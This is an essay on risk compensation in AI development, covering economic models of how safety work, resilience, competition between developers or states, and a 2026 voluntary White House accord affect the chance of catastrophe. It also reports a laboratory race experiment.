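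### Safer cars, bolder drivers

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. In the best-known study, from 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, measures this effect by comparing the actual reduction in harm with the reduction engineers would expect if road users behaved exactly as before. If a new guardrail is expected to cut deaths among drivers who hit it by 10 percent, but deaths fall by only 6 percent, changes in driving have cancelled 40 percent of the expected gain. If deaths rise, those changes have cancelled more than the whole gain.

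Researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit of safer cars drivers give back by taking more risks. Many later studies found little or no such compensation, as the economist Philip Trammell acknowledges in *notes on risk compensation*, but he doesn't dismiss the effect. Drivers would surely take more care if carmakers removed the seat belts and fixed a metal spike to the steering wheel. They may also take years to notice that their cars are safer, so a study of the first few years could miss the change. That is a fair point, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. The evidence for a large effect seems strongest in NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win the race. This weakens the case for expecting AI developers, who are also competing, to behave like ordinary motorists.

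Risk compensation can also shift harm onto other people. According to Time, the risk researcher John Adams believes that a driver with a seat belt, air bags and anti-skid brakes may drive more daringly and so endanger cyclists, pedestrians and passengers.

### One developer with nobody to beat

Trammell works out the logic for a single AI developer, without any rivals. Let C be the capability of the AI that the developer deploys, and S the amount of safety work that other people have done. The chance of survival, meaning that the AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, is e^(−C/S). The developer's payoff is C + k if all goes well and zero after a catastrophe, so k measures how much better life without the AI would be than a catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximise

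(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Adding a little capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The two rates are equal when C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing. Otherwise, the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

The table shows the results for k = 1. In the last column the developer can't raise C above 3.

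| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 11.4 | 90% |

If nothing limits capability, every improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer still considers this worthwhile because it values the extra capability more than it minds the extra danger. Trammell compares capability to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work is like a better way of growing carrots, which makes carrots cheaper. People then buy more carrots, but not necessarily more potatoes.

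The result depends on k. If the developer thinks life without AI would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without AI would be even worse, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. With k = −1, the chance rises from 14 percent at S = 1 to 33 percent at S = 10.

A developer that overestimates the safety work takes even more risk. Suppose S is 4 but the developer believes it is 8. It then chooses a capability of 7, and the chance of survival is 17 percent instead of 47 percent. So promoters who exaggerate what a safety tool can do might cause harm even if the tool works. A commenter on the post sensibly concluded that it is worth telling people when a project has reduced risk less than they think.

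### Why flying became safer anyway

If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements probably increased the number of deaths because more people chose to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness. A pilot who ignored every precaution could save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money.

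The last column of the table shows the same pattern. Once the developer has all the capability it can use, it has no reason to trade additional safety for more capability, so the chance of survival rises. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds an interactive model of AI competition with the political scientist Robert Trager and others, reaches a similar conclusion for competing companies. Safety improvements always reduce risk when companies already push performance as far as is practical, but if companies are holding back out of caution, small improvements may only encourage them to hold back less.

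A lot depends on how much AI developers are holding back. One commenter told Trammell that developers weren't meaningfully restraining themselves and might never do so, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once developers could build systems that promise enormous benefits and carry large risks. There is some restraint now, such as Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos. If the defenders with early access repair their software faster, Anthropic can release such models sooner, which would be a mild and possibly reasonable form of risk compensation.

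Even if developers eventually cancel out the whole safety gain by building more capable models, people are safer until they do. A legal limit on capability would stop them from doing this. Trammell suggests combining safety work with such a limit, or giving developers better evidence of how dangerous their models are.

### Resilience is different from safety work

Safety work makes a particular AI system less likely to cause a disaster, and resilience limits the damage if one happens. Trammell models only safety work, but the same formula can show what might happen with resilience.

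Suppose S is 2 and k is 1, so the developer chooses C = 1 and the chance of disaster is 39 percent. If resilience then halves the harm from a disaster, k falls to 0.5. The developer has less to fear and raises C to 1.5, which raises the chance of disaster to 53 percent. If a disaster would have done 100 units of harm before the improvement in resilience, expected harm falls from 39 to 26 units. It would have fallen to 20 if the developer had kept C at 1, so the developer's reaction cancels about a third of the gain, but people are still better off.

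Resilience can increase expected harm if the developer would otherwise deploy nothing. With S = 1 and k = 1, the developer deploys nothing and does no harm. If resilience halves the harm from a disaster, it deploys a system with C = 0.5, and expected harm rises from zero to 20 units. This case should worry supporters of selective acceleration most, but it requires a developer that would have deployed nothing because of the danger, and no frontier developer is doing that.

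The calculation also depends on the developer caring about the harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, in which someone takes risks because other people will bear the harm. If a developer already ignores what hackers might do to small waterworks with its models, protecting the waterworks gives it no reason to change its behavior. So a callous developer is less likely than a conscientious one to respond to better protection by taking more risk.

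### When several developers or states compete

Competition makes risk compensation worse because each company fears that its rivals will use the added safety to move faster. Modeling Cooperation describes a scenario in which everyone learns of and uses a breakthrough that makes many AI systems easy to align. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before, because each company has moved to a riskier and more capable design. The group thinks competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough, but calls a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice because it requires rather special assumptions.

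Stafford and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, find that risk can increase in a race between two states for a powerful military technology. In every period, each state may learn more about the technology. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Waiting may be worthwhile because a state that waits long enough to master the technology can deploy it without danger.

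In one example, two rival states are only mildly hostile and one starts ahead. The table gives the chance, calculated from the example's settings, that the race ends in disaster if the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour that neither wants to abandon.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
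| 22% | Neither deploys its most powerful version before mastering it | about 4% |
| 18% | Both deploy it if the laggard catches up | about 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy it from the start | about 17% |
| 5% | Both deploy it from the start | about 5% |

Cutting the risk of an attempt from 22 to 16 percent roughly quadruples the overall danger. Further cuts reduce the danger, because by then neither state is holding back at all. But even at a 5 percent risk, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22 percent.

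In this model, more hostility never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Hostility also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter enemies were already holding back less. Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had avoided for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remain. Researchers might therefore do better to share their results only once they can make such weapons much safer, or to work on the safety of a less powerful alternative.

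What a small lead is worth matters too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance gives a large advantage in the chance of winning. For two states with performance k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness. Suppose one state leads by 0.1. If m is 1, it wins 52 percent of the time, so cutting corners on safety to gain that lead is hardly worthwhile. If m is 10, it wins 73 percent of the time, and if m is 50, more than 99 percent. In this model more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and as m approaches zero the states take no risk at all.

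Emery-Xu and colleagues see something similar in the history of the atomic bomb. Scientists published important work on fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, and became secretive as success began to look likely. The war was also getting worse in those years, which could also explain the secrecy, so the example fits the theory but is weak evidence for it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if somebody succeeds. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay and try to win.

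Revenue from beneficial uses gives AI firms more resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the result safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. With many firms, the extra money adds to the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, likewise find that cheaper computing can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. A hospital's payments to an AI developer may therefore bring powerful AI closer without making the result more dangerous.

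According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can push firms to deploy AI too early, but competition can also lead a firm to wait so it can learn from its rivals' experiments.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan quantifies the contest between developers, using the same takeoff period as in the estimates of what one programme adds to the race. Three frontier developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent.

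The developers go too fast because each hopes to take the prize from the others and counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan removes these two reasons one at a time.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
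| Arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the danger they create, the chance starts at 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

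If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second, an average of 44 percent. So the prize is the main cause of the danger only if one starts out fairly pessimistic about AI.

The importance of the contest is also partly built into the model. Gan assumed that racing developers devote half their computing power to capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The figure is realistic, since OpenAI gave about the same share to research in 2025. But the model shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain that choice, and developers may have other reasons to use so much computing power on research, such as believing that the danger is small.

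The common rule is also extreme. It leaves almost no computing power for capability research and doesn't account for what patients and other customers lose by waiting four more years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Improving safety without a common rule gives a less alarming result than Trammell's. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, this response also cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. One reason it doesn't cancel more is that the developers were already going fast.

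### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not cover how fast companies develop AI.

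In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. A developer there accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

hurdle = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. Audits don't change anything on the right-hand side.

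Audits could still make the race safer by getting developers to do more safety work. If every developer spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The same effort combined with a common rule would lower it to 4 percent. Gan doesn't model whether outside auditors would catch a dangerous system before its release, the main benefit the accord's supporters would hope for.

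In the model, a promise to slow down would also fail unless it bound all three developers. If one developer cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

### Protection that shrinks the prize

None of these models compares different kinds of protection, but together they suggest a distinction that matters for selective acceleration. Some protection limits the damage from an accident or attack without reducing the prize for winning the race. Air filters, for example, could save many lives in an epidemic, but the first company or country to build the most powerful AI would gain just as much whether or not its rivals had them.

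Other kinds of protection make a lead less decisive. Suppose the first country to build a much stronger AI system could use it to break into its rivals' power grids and military networks. If those rivals had already repaired their software, the leader would gain less from winning and its rivals would lose less by coming second. Both sides would then have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. In the simplest version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, halving the harm from losing doubles the safety each state chooses, until the technology is completely safe.

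Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Reducing the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Making a head start count for half as much has almost the same effect, since these two quantities, κ and π, appear in the formula only as a product. Increasing the prize to three-quarters speeds up the race and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

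But the prize Gan describes is commercial, and securing power grids wouldn't make it smaller. Doing so might make it larger, since developers already compete to sell to defenders. A defensive programme could therefore weaken the race between states while giving companies more reason to race. Buying protection from several suppliers would help to avoid this.

Protection that only the leader has can also raise the stakes. As with Nielsen's missile shield, a country whose networks were secure might feel freer to break into those of others. If the aim is to make a lead less decisive, the countries and companies most likely to lose the race need the protection most. This is politically awkward because few American taxpayers would pay to secure a waterworks in China, though they may be glad to secure one in Minnesota.

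Developers could also make winning the race less valuable by agreeing to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a promise that the winner will share its extraordinary profits. When no developer is clearly ahead, such a promise can often make the race fully safe in theory and leave every developer better off. Publishing all research immediately has a similar effect in Gan's model, because nobody can get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

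### A race in the laboratory

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired participants and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, participants chose either "safe" development, which moved their company forward one step, or "unsafe" development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

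A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the game. Making fewer unsafe choices reduced this risk proportionally. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always played safe would expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe would expect 61 units each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

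Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But people in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. The data also did not support the prediction that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

Members of the 10 percent group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, which looks like a small amount of risk compensation. At those rates, an average player who won would face a risk of about 6 percent, compared with 33 percent in the 60 percent group. Had people behaved the same way in both groups, the risk would have fallen to 5.6 percent, so the change in behavior offset only about 3 percent of the reduction. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the 10 percent group later and it included many more South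 Africans. Once they adjusted for such factors, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable.

Rivals' behaviour seemed to matter more. In the simpler analyses, the odds of someone choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high when their competitor had just done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But the researchers hadn't planned these analyses, and it is hard to tell whether people copied each other or were both reckless from the start. The effect was smaller and less certain in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

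The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically reliable in only one of the two full analyses. In one of the simpler analyses, players who were ahead seemed slightly more inclined to take risks. The idea is still plausible, and Stafford and colleagues also expect a laggard to cut corners if it still has a decent chance of winning and hates to lose.

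The experiment differs from frontier AI development because participants played for £2 and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also gave every pair the same prize and the same kind of rival, so their results can't show whether a smaller prize would make people more careful. A follow-up could test this cheaply by keeping the risks fixed and giving the loser part of the 100 units.
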